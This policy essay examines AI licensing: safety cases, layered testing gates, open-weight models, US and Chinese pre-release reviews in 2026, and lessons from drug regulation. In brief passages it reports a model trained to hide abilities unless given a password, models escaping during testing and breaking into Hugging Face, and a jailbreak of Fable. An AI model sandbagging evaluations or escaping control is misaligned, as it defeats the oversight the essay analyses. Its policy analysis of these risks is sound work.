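A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies already write safety cases to build and operate nuclear power plants. *Certified Safe* suggests using goal structuring notation, a standard way of drawing the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

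Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model to 200 vetted companies will not help anyone make a biological weapon. It might argue that the model cannot guide an untrained person through the hardest steps, citing a trial in which volunteers attempted harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. It might also argue that filters block dangerous requests, citing a report from outside experts who spent weeks trying to get past them, and that nobody can steal the weights, citing the results of a mock break-in.

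The regulator can challenge each part of the safety case. It can ask whether the volunteers had enough time to learn to use the model well, whether the experts knew the latest techniques, and whether the staged break-in included a bribed employee. A safety case makes such questions easier to ask because the developer has to explain why its evidence supports its claim. It also suits unfamiliar models better than a fixed checklist, which may not cover a new kind of ability.

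The main weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking the licence writes the argument and chooses the evidence. An RAF Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A licensing authority could reduce this bias by paying a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous.

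Timing is another difficulty. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes an approval scheme in which developers would make a safety case for a model's release before they start to develop it. The developer would have no test results at that stage, so it would have to rely on forecasts, earlier models and promised precautions. This evidence may be enough to show that the developer can contain a model and stop its training, which is what matters at the second gate, but it is much too weak to decide whether the public should be able to use the model.

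### How errors add up across gates

Several gates should catch more dangerous models than one, but how many more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. All the numbers in this example are assumed. Three gates test for dangerous abilities, and each catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and misses 40 per cent. If their errors are independent, the share that passes all three is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent

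If all three gates miss the same models, the second and third add nothing, and 40 per cent get through.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 30 per cent of dangerous models have an ability that none of the three tests can reveal, while each gate independently catches six-sevenths of the others. Each gate still catches 60 per cent overall, since six-sevenths of 70 is 60. But the share that passes all three is now:

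0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)^3 = 0.302, or about 30 per cent

A fourth gate of the same kind would hardly change this figure. If the third gate instead used a different kind of test, one that catches only half of dangerous models but works equally well on the hidden abilities, the share that gets through would fall by nearly half, to about 16 per cent. This would happen even though the new test is worse on average than the old one.

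Gates also stop safe models by mistake. If each gate wrongly stops 5 per cent of them and the errors are independent, the share stopped at least once is:

1 − 0.95^3 = 0.143, or about 14 per cent

If the gates all made the same mistakes, the figure would be only 5 per cent. Using different kinds of test therefore catches more dangerous models but also tends to stop more safe ones.

Suppose that 100 models apply and 10 of them are dangerous. If the gates' errors are independent, the three gates would stop about nine dangerous models and 13 safe ones, so more than half of the stopped models would be safe. That is tolerable if being stopped usually means another two weeks of tests, but would be hard to defend if it meant a permanent refusal.

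Tests built on the same methods are likely to share errors. They often use the same published questions, so they all miss any danger those questions leave out. Testers also rely on the same techniques to get the best performance out of a model. Before people knew to ask models to reason step by step, every test underestimated what models could do. The model itself can also cause shared errors. *Certified Safe* cites research showing that developers can train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. Every test that leaves out the password then gives the same wrong result.

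Volkswagen's emissions fraud worked in a similar way. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test many times and got the same wrong answer. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

A licensing authority should therefore use different methods at each gate. It could examine the model's internal workings before internal use, run trials with human volunteers before the limited release, and study records of real use before the general release. The three checks would still miss some of the same dangers, particularly if all the testers started from the same list.

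### Delay and weak tests

The most common objection to licensing is that the delay may let rivals catch up. Salvador rates 12 obstacles to his own scheme and classes five as "deep", meaning the scheme will not succeed without much more work. One of the five is the effect of delay on America's lead in AI. Under the time limits assumed above, the third, fourth and fifth gates could take 89 days after training, and the limited release itself would take longer still.

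Some of that delay is avoidable. Training lasts for months, and the regulator and developer can use that time to agree on the requirements and plan the tests. The developer can also submit each result when it is ready instead of waiting for a complete file. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that do not significantly increase a model's capabilities. Not all of the 89 days would be extra, since developers already test models before release. But a regulator can meet almost any deadline if it can pause the review period by demanding more tests on the last day, so the law would also need to limit how often it can do this.

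Writing the rules is a slower part of the process, and Mark and Scher warn that American administrative procedure may be too burdensome for a technology that moves this fast. According to *Certified Safe*, virtually all benchmarks for frontier models become too easy to be useful within a few years, so a rule that names a particular benchmark may soon be out of date. The FAA gets round a similar problem by publishing guidance on how to comply with its rules. An AI regulator could keep broad requirements in its rules and name current tests in its guidance, which it can change more quickly. But guidance is not binding in the way a rule is, so a developer could argue that some other test was just as good.

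A more serious objection is that the tests themselves are weak. FAA rules can be exact. An aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, which an engineer can check with a stopwatch, and the expected number of casualties from a rocket launch must not exceed 0.0001. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model, or write an equally exact test of whether it will deceive its users.

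Salvador recommends that a regulator begin with broad principles and move towards exact rules as it learns. He also argues that licensing would encourage developers to invent better tests, because they could not sell their models without them. This argument is only partly convincing, because developers would have at least as much reason to invent tests that their models could pass. The regulator would need its own researchers to judge whether a new test was better or just one that the developer's model could pass.

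Staged licensing can still be useful when tests are weak, because a regulator that is unsure about a model has more reason to let 200 companies try it before 200 million people do. But weak tests are a good reason not to describe a licensed model as safe. A licence would mean that the regulator had looked for certain dangers and not found them, and customers could easily mistake this for a guarantee.

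### Open-weight models

Withdrawing a licence does not work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall the copies, as with the leaked LLaMA weights. The licence's conditions are also hard to enforce, because users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Mark and Scher would have separate gates for publishing a model's weights and for offering access through an API, which lets customers' software use a model on the developer's servers. In the six-gate design, general release would normally mean access through the developer's servers, and publishing the weights would need separate approval.

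The tests would also have to be different. *Certified Safe* recommends that testers use whatever methods users would have after release. For an open-weight model, these include retraining it to remove the safeguards. Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but refuses 99.9 per cent of requests for help. It might qualify for access through the developer's servers, where the developer can spot people who keep trying and close their accounts. But it should not be released openly, because users could retrain it to stop refusing.

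Critics can fairly object that such a test would keep the most capable models closed. Open weights let academics study models without a company's permission and let small firms build products without depending on a supplier that might raise its prices. One answer is to delay publication instead of forbidding it. If a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, a year of restricted access would give software companies time to fix many of the ones it can find. The regulator would also have a year of incident records to learn from.

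A delay helps less with biological weapons, because new defences against a pathogen can take much longer to develop than a software update. Users will also keep finding ways to make a published model more capable, so the regulator would need to leave a margin for abilities its own testers could not bring out. ControlAI's application licence would in principle cover people who enhance a licensed model, but no regulator could find everyone who had downloaded one. A national licence also would not stop a developer in another country from publishing weights.

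### Harm before release

A licence that applies only to release comes too late if a rival state steals the model from a poorly secured data centre, or if the model breaks out during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

Smith describes a cheaper alternative to separate licences, a single licence at release that the developer gets only if it also trained the model securely. This would encourage developers to take care, but refusing the licence would not recover a model that had already been stolen. If a separate licence were required before training, an inspector could check the data centre's security and the isolation of its test environments while there was still time to fix any problems.

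Those gates work only if developers respect them. Frontier training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Belfield describes one way to look for secret runs, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is running.

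Secret internal use is much harder to detect. After a properly supervised training run, a company could copy the finished model and let its engineers use it before the regulator gave permission. It could also get approval for one model and quietly deploy another. Salvador includes both among his five deep problems. The regulator could make unannounced inspections and check the hardware, but it would probably depend heavily on employees willing to report their employers. In the Volkswagen case, an employee defied his supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the software. A licensing law would therefore need strong protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps rewards like those the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays.

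Salvador expects most developers to obey the rules because they will soon need approval for their next model. He accepts that a company would be more tempted to cheat if it thought it was close to building an immensely valuable system. Such a system might also be among the most dangerous, so the regulator could not rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms with it.

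## Government review before release in the United States and China

No government has adopted a staged licence as detailed as those proposals, but American and Chinese officials have both decided when particular AI models could be released to the public. Neither government calls its system a licence. Since 2023, China has used a published procedure called filing, in which the authorities assess and record a public AI service before its launch. American officials improvised their system in the summer of 2026 from an executive order, an export control and a request to a company.

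### The order of 2 June

After Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, White House officials briefed the leading AI companies on plans for early access to new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models.

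President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft asked for government access to models up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes that review as mandatory. If she is right, the order Trump signed on 2 June dropped a legal duty as well as shortening the access period by 60 days.

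The signed White House order sets up a voluntary process that uses the classified benchmark. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will count as a covered frontier model. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

Press accounts often got the timing of the 30 days wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), for example, put them before the model's broader release, but the order puts them before the model's release to partners. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to 50 banks and software companies on 1 September and launch it publicly on 1 November. Under the order, government access could begin on 2 August, 91 days before the public launch.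 By the newspaper's account, it would begin on 2 October, a month after these partners started using the model.

The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public launch. It also gives no clear starting point for the 30 days if a developer has no partners and releases directly to the public.

Early access lets the partners test a model and repair their own software before criminals get it, while companies left off the list have less time for repairs. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate.

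No part of the process ends with a decision to approve or refuse a model. The order states that nothing in its third section, which contains the whole review process, authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But this disclaimer applies only to the third section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer that felt the voluntary review had become compulsory could not sue based on the disclaimer.

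### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted partners who do defensive security work. On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

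The government was reacting to a jailbreak for Fable, a way of wording requests that gets round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found it. The government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account of the government's position, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

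Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no specific reason and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if this was enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

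Anthropic later tested its claim on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. If these results are right, the export control did little to keep that ability from foreign hackers, who could have used Kimi. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself, and they cover only the jailbreak it was shown, so they don't rule out a worse one.

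The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to approved American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and customers got Fable back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

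Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models" (quoted in Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department also reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

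### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June, while Fable was still switched off, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that he had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. The administration gave the broad launch a "green light" on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay lasted 12 days, compared with 18 for Anthropic's.

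No public order required OpenAI to wait. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Hadas Gold, 2026). Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### The unpublished August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to turn the review into a working framework. It was "complete by the deadline", a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on 4 August officials presented it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials did not plan to publish the framework. Only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and even they could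 not take the final text away. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that the companies had sent edits to an earlier draft, but that nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the document.

Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), citing some of these people, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The order contains no such limit, so officials seem to have narrowed its scope. The framework also has no procedure for companies to report publicly on harm a model causes before release, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

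The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall published weights. A company could avoid the review by choosing the riskier kind of release. A practical reason for the exemption is that covering open models might burden American ones while leaving their Chinese rivals untouched. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who doubts that Chinese developers care about that. Officials nevertheless told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

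The public has no official list of the models that the government has since reviewed, its findings or the conditions that officials attached. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Officials have also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to stop publishing reports on its reviews while the order takes effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Reviews have probably continued, because Anthropic promised expanded early access to future models and Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

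### How far this works like a licence

Critics on both left and right call the result de facto licensing. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it, because the punishment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to everyone else. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that officials were "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

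The administration describes its policy as cooperation. In the order, it writes of "working collaboratively with the private sector" and of refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which suggests that the release needed the department's permission.

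For 18 days in June, Anthropic's models were subject to licensing in the ordinary legal sense, not just de facto. An export law that was not written with chatbots in mind required the company to get a government licence before giving foreigners access. In practice, Anthropic could not avoid this requirement without cutting off Americans too. It regained its freedom to provide access after accepting conditions.

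GPT-5.6 fits the label better. OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request, but it had just seen a rival lose its two best models within hours, which gave the request a lot of weight. OpenAI might have agreed even without that example, since it was already cooperating with the government and the delay was short. Altman's phrase "bad news" suggests he was reluctant, but it doesn't show what he would have done if refusing had been safe.

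The evidence for de facto licensing is weakest for the period since August. Under a standing system, a developer that refused review could expect officials to retaliate. The clearest test would be for a company to refuse and release a frontier model anyway, but outsiders might not notice if this happened, because the government does not announce who takes part. The claim that review works as de facto licensing is well supported for two launches in the summer of 2026. It is plausible but unproven that it applies to every later model.

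### Was model access an export?

The export control was also legally questionable. Commerce imposed it through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China. But Rozenshtein says it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

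Commerce relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If an American engineer hands controlled blueprints to a Russian colleague in Texas, the law treats the blueprints as exported to Russia. The rule applies to the release of technology or source code, but a chatbot's customer may not receive either, because they get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls do not cover it.

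The government could argue that a foreign laboratory might eventually obtain the technology through distillation, by training its own model on the answers. But the export rules let companies share a finished program with foreigners in the United States even though a determined engineer could work backwards from it to the source code. If sharing a program does not count as a release despite that risk, the risk of distillation probably should not make access to a model a release either. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but it would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking all foreigners from using the model, even for harmless tasks such as help with a spreadsheet.

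The letter also cited a regulation that covers military-intelligence users in a list of countries including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreign nationals from every country. The theory works best for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But applying it to those employees would exclude some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

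None of this helped Anthropic in June, because it complied within hours and a court case takes months. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may have little left to decide. A government can still use a power with a doubtful legal basis to control releases if no company can wait for a ruling.

### Secrecy and favouritism

More than two dozen organisations from left and right called for the framework's publication in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued to obtain the document, according to Stan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reports. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it had not published the framework.

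The argument for keeping the benchmark secret also applies to any hacking tests in the framework, but not to the timetable, the definition of a covered model, the grounds for delaying a release or how officials choose partners. Officials could publish all of these without revealing the tests.

Secrecy also gives large companies an advantage. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that outsiders will not learn what the criteria are, which companies were invited or who the trusted partners are. A start-up that nobody briefed has to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing how long it takes or what could go wrong, while its biggest competitors have read the rules and helped to edit them. Stan notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This is less damaging for now because open models are exempt, but it would matter a great deal if officials extended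 the framework to them.

Favouritism is harder to prove. Conner imagines a president who lets the Republican Party's national committee use a new model before an election and makes the Democrats wait, or one who delays a company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. He does not claim that either has happened, but argues that nobody outside would know. The order lacks criteria for choosing partners and does not require officials to name them.

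Anthropic's case gives some support to the worry. The Pentagon had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the export control by writing that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. If Sacks's account is accurate, a simpler explanation for the difference in treatment is that OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic refused one. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

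On 4 August, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a clear public framework, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Anthropic also wants the power to block unsafe models to be established by statute, and its draft bill would do this.

### Who must file in China

China's rules have been public from the start. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" needs a security assessment and a filing. Officials read that phrase broadly, so in practice it covers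 almost any chatbot open to the public.

In China, the duty to file therefore depends on whether a developer offers its model to the public. A company with 20 employees has to file if it offers the public a modest chatbot of its own, whereas a large laboratory can train a far more capable model and use it internally without filing. The measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the Chinese public. Unlike the staged licence described earlier, they have no separate stage for internal use, and they are hard to apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no service.

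A filing goes through local officials first:

1. The company tests its service against the national standard, or hires somebody to do it, and writes a security assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the service themselves. They can send the application back for changes.
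4. If they are satisfied, they pass it to the CAC in Beijing, which carries out its own review.
5. A successful service receives a filing number, and the authorities add it to a public list.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually only has to register the app with the provincial office, without a new national review of the underlying model.

The measures set no deadline for the review. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said the company had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear. It asked its peers what to change, guessed, and passed on the second attempt after months. This company's experience may not be typical, but it shows that an applicant can have the published standard and still not know why it failed.

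The CAC had recorded 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, and the total has probably grown since. Many of these services are narrow products, such as assistants for a bank's customers or tools for doctors, rather than frontier models. Still, the totals show that officials can run a pre-release review on a large scale, at least when much of the testing consists of asking questions and checking the answers.

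### What the Chinese standard tests

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from 2024. The T marks it as a recommended standard, so compliance is voluntary in theory, but companies applying for a filing have good reason to follow it. To do so, a company writes three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and scores its model's answers.

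| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A model that refuses every question could pass the second test but would fail the third. The third test includes questions on China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and a chatbot has to give answers that officials find acceptable rather than decline to discuss China.

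The pass marks are less strict than they look. In the refusal test a model can answer up to 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. Suppose a model really refuses only 93 per cent of such questions. On average it would fail 21 of them, but the sample is random, and the model has about a 10 per cent chance of failing 15 or fewer. If the company quietly drew five separate samples and reported the best, the chance of at least one pass would be:

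1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 41 per cent

The officials' own tests make this trick less useful, because the company does not choose their questions.

Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. Nine are types of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. Five are commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy, and the last two involve unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The authorities give priority to the first two groups. Each of those 17 risks needs at least 50 questions in the general bank, compared with at least 20 for each of the others, and the refusal bank covers only those 17.

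Political control is a central purpose of China's review, though not the only one. According to the Financial Times, many of the questions that officials themselves put to models concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. But a rule against leaking personal data or giving unreliable medical advice would look ordinary in most democracies.

Dangerous capabilities get far less attention. A question about making a bomb could come under terrorism, but the list has no separate entry for designing a pathogen, finding software vulnerabilities or escaping a developer's control. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but included no questions or pass marks for these risks. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 also discusses loss of control and weapons, but only as guidance.

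The form of the test is also a problem, because counting refusals shows how a model responds to plain questions, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities has to measure what a skilled person could get it to do with days of effort. A 5 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but at that rate somebody who asked for instructions on making a pathogen in 20 different wordings could expect one useful answer. Chinese agencies may test the strongest models for such dangers elsewhere, but the published standard does not make such testing a condition of filing.

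### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order for voluntary review; export control law for Mythos and Fable | Measures issued by seven agencies |
| What brings a model in | Advanced cyber capabilities under the order; reportedly closed, state-of-the-art models under the framework | A service open to the public that could influence opinion |
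| Published criteria | None; the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished | A detailed standard, though officials also ask questions of their own |
| Main subject of testing | Hacking ability and safeguards against misuse | Political and other unlawful content |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to partners; delays of 18 and 12 days in June and July 2026 | No deadline; reportedly months in at least one case |
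| Appeal | None under the order; limited for export controls | Possible in principle, rare if it happens at all |

Both governments have a legal reason to avoid the word "licence". An American president needs authority from Congress to require one. In China, the Administrative Licensing Law largely reserves the power to create licences for the legislature and the State Council, or cabinet, so a regulator such as the CAC cannot create one in its own rules. China's filing procedure nevertheless works as an approval, because a company cannot lawfully open a covered chatbot to the public until the authorities accept its filing. A filing is supposed to record something a company is already entitled to do.

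China's system is closer to a licence in one respect, because it applies to every covered service and companies know about it in advance. Chinese developers can practise the published tests before they apply, while an American developer may not know whether its model is covered until the NSA tells it. The American approach is more selective, and its few known delays were shorter, but the June controls removed a model that Anthropic said it had already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Chinese regulators can also order a service to stop, but their filing system is designed to catch problems before launch, when fewer customers depend on the product.

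The two reviews would also miss different things. A model that could break into a power station's computers might pass the Chinese tests if it answered political questions correctly and refused obvious requests for violence. The American review would not cover a chatbot that invented medical advice or insulted an ethnic group unless it was also good at hacking. The American focus is better for a government worried about catastrophic misuse, even though the American procedure is worse. China could adapt its procedure fairly easily on paper by adding tests for such misuse to its standard, but finding enough people to carry them out would be much harder. A provincial official can judge a chatbot's answer about history but probably not its ability to attack a computer network.

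Companies in both countries have few ways to challenge a decision against them. American export rules allow an appeal to an under secretary of commerce, who belongs to the department that made the decision. Congress has exempted the department's export decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. A Chinese company can in principle ask for administrative reconsideration or sue, but no major AI developer is known to have done so over a filing, and one that did would still need the same officials to accept its next model. Anthropic was in a similar position in June 2026, when it called the order a misunderstanding, obeyed it and negotiated.

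## What licensing has achieved in aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Nobody has measured whether the American or Chinese reviews prevent harm, and no frontier AI licence has run long enough for anyone to evaluate it. Supporters of licensing therefore point to older industries. Mark and Scher use aviation as a model for certifying a design, medicines for controlling development in stages, and nuclear power for requiring protection against accidents. The best evidence comes from medicines, because there are thousands of drugs and researchers can compare countries, periods and trial results.

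### Medicines and the law of 1962

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. A phase 1 trial gives the drug to 20 to 100 volunteers to find a safe dose. Phase 2 looks for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 people. The FDA estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1, 33 per cent from phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from phase 3, so six or seven in 100 get through all three. The process is in effect a staged licence, so few people take a drug while little is known about it.

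Modern drug licensing dates from the thalidomide disaster. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, but that law barely regulated experiments with drugs before they went on sale. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten women who took it in early pregnancy had babies with deformities.

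Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to submit plans for human trials in advance. It also removed the FDA's deadline for a decision. Applications grew much longer. Seidman notes that Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 law is by Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He needed to know how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, so he fitted a simple model to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward:

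n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) that companies introduce in a year. X and P measure recent prescriptions and spending on doctors, N is the number of such drugs already introduced, and the other letters are constants. A growing market encourages new drugs, and a large existing stock reduces the need for more. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

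A fall of that size would benefit patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors fooled by exaggerated claims before 1962 would have prescribed less of a new drug after four years' experience of it. Demand hardly fell, so he concluded that the law had prevented very little waste. He then estimated that, before the law, a typical year's new drugs were worth $491 million more to patients than they cost. After the law, the figure was $82 million, a loss of roughly $400 million a year. If a drug's benefits last only 15 years, the loss is about $330 million. Peltzman compared the effect to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

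FDA officials replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before the law, and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. The first point does little to weaken Peltzman's argument, because his model accounts for the earlier fall. The second would be a stronger objection, but it depended on the officials' own judgement of which drugs were important. According to Seidman, Peltzman later said that an unpublished version of their list showed a significant change.

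Peltzman's argument is weakest in assuming that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Many patients recover anyway, and doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. The 1962 law also made the FDA review older drugs, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Those products may not have sold well, but the result is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding that waste was trivial. His 1973 paper also left out the law's effects on safety.

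William Wardell, a pharmacologist, instead compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from stricter rules. FDA officials took him more seriously than Peltzman because he discussed particular drugs. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one very sceptical official had been able to block them. But practolol, a heart drug that critics said Americans were missing, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

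The 1962 law very probably reduced the number of new drugs, but whether it did more harm than good is much less certain. An AI licence could also discourage some products, so any evaluation would have to estimate what developers would have built without it. In the 1970s, an FDA commissioner complained that Congress had held hearings only on drugs the agency had approved, never on its failure to approve one. An AI regulator might face more pressure to approve than the FDA did, because governments worry about falling behind their rivals.

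Regulators can sometimes approve products faster without accepting weaker evidence. *Peltzman Revisited* credits accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits, and the first COVID-19 vaccines were still tested before approval in randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs
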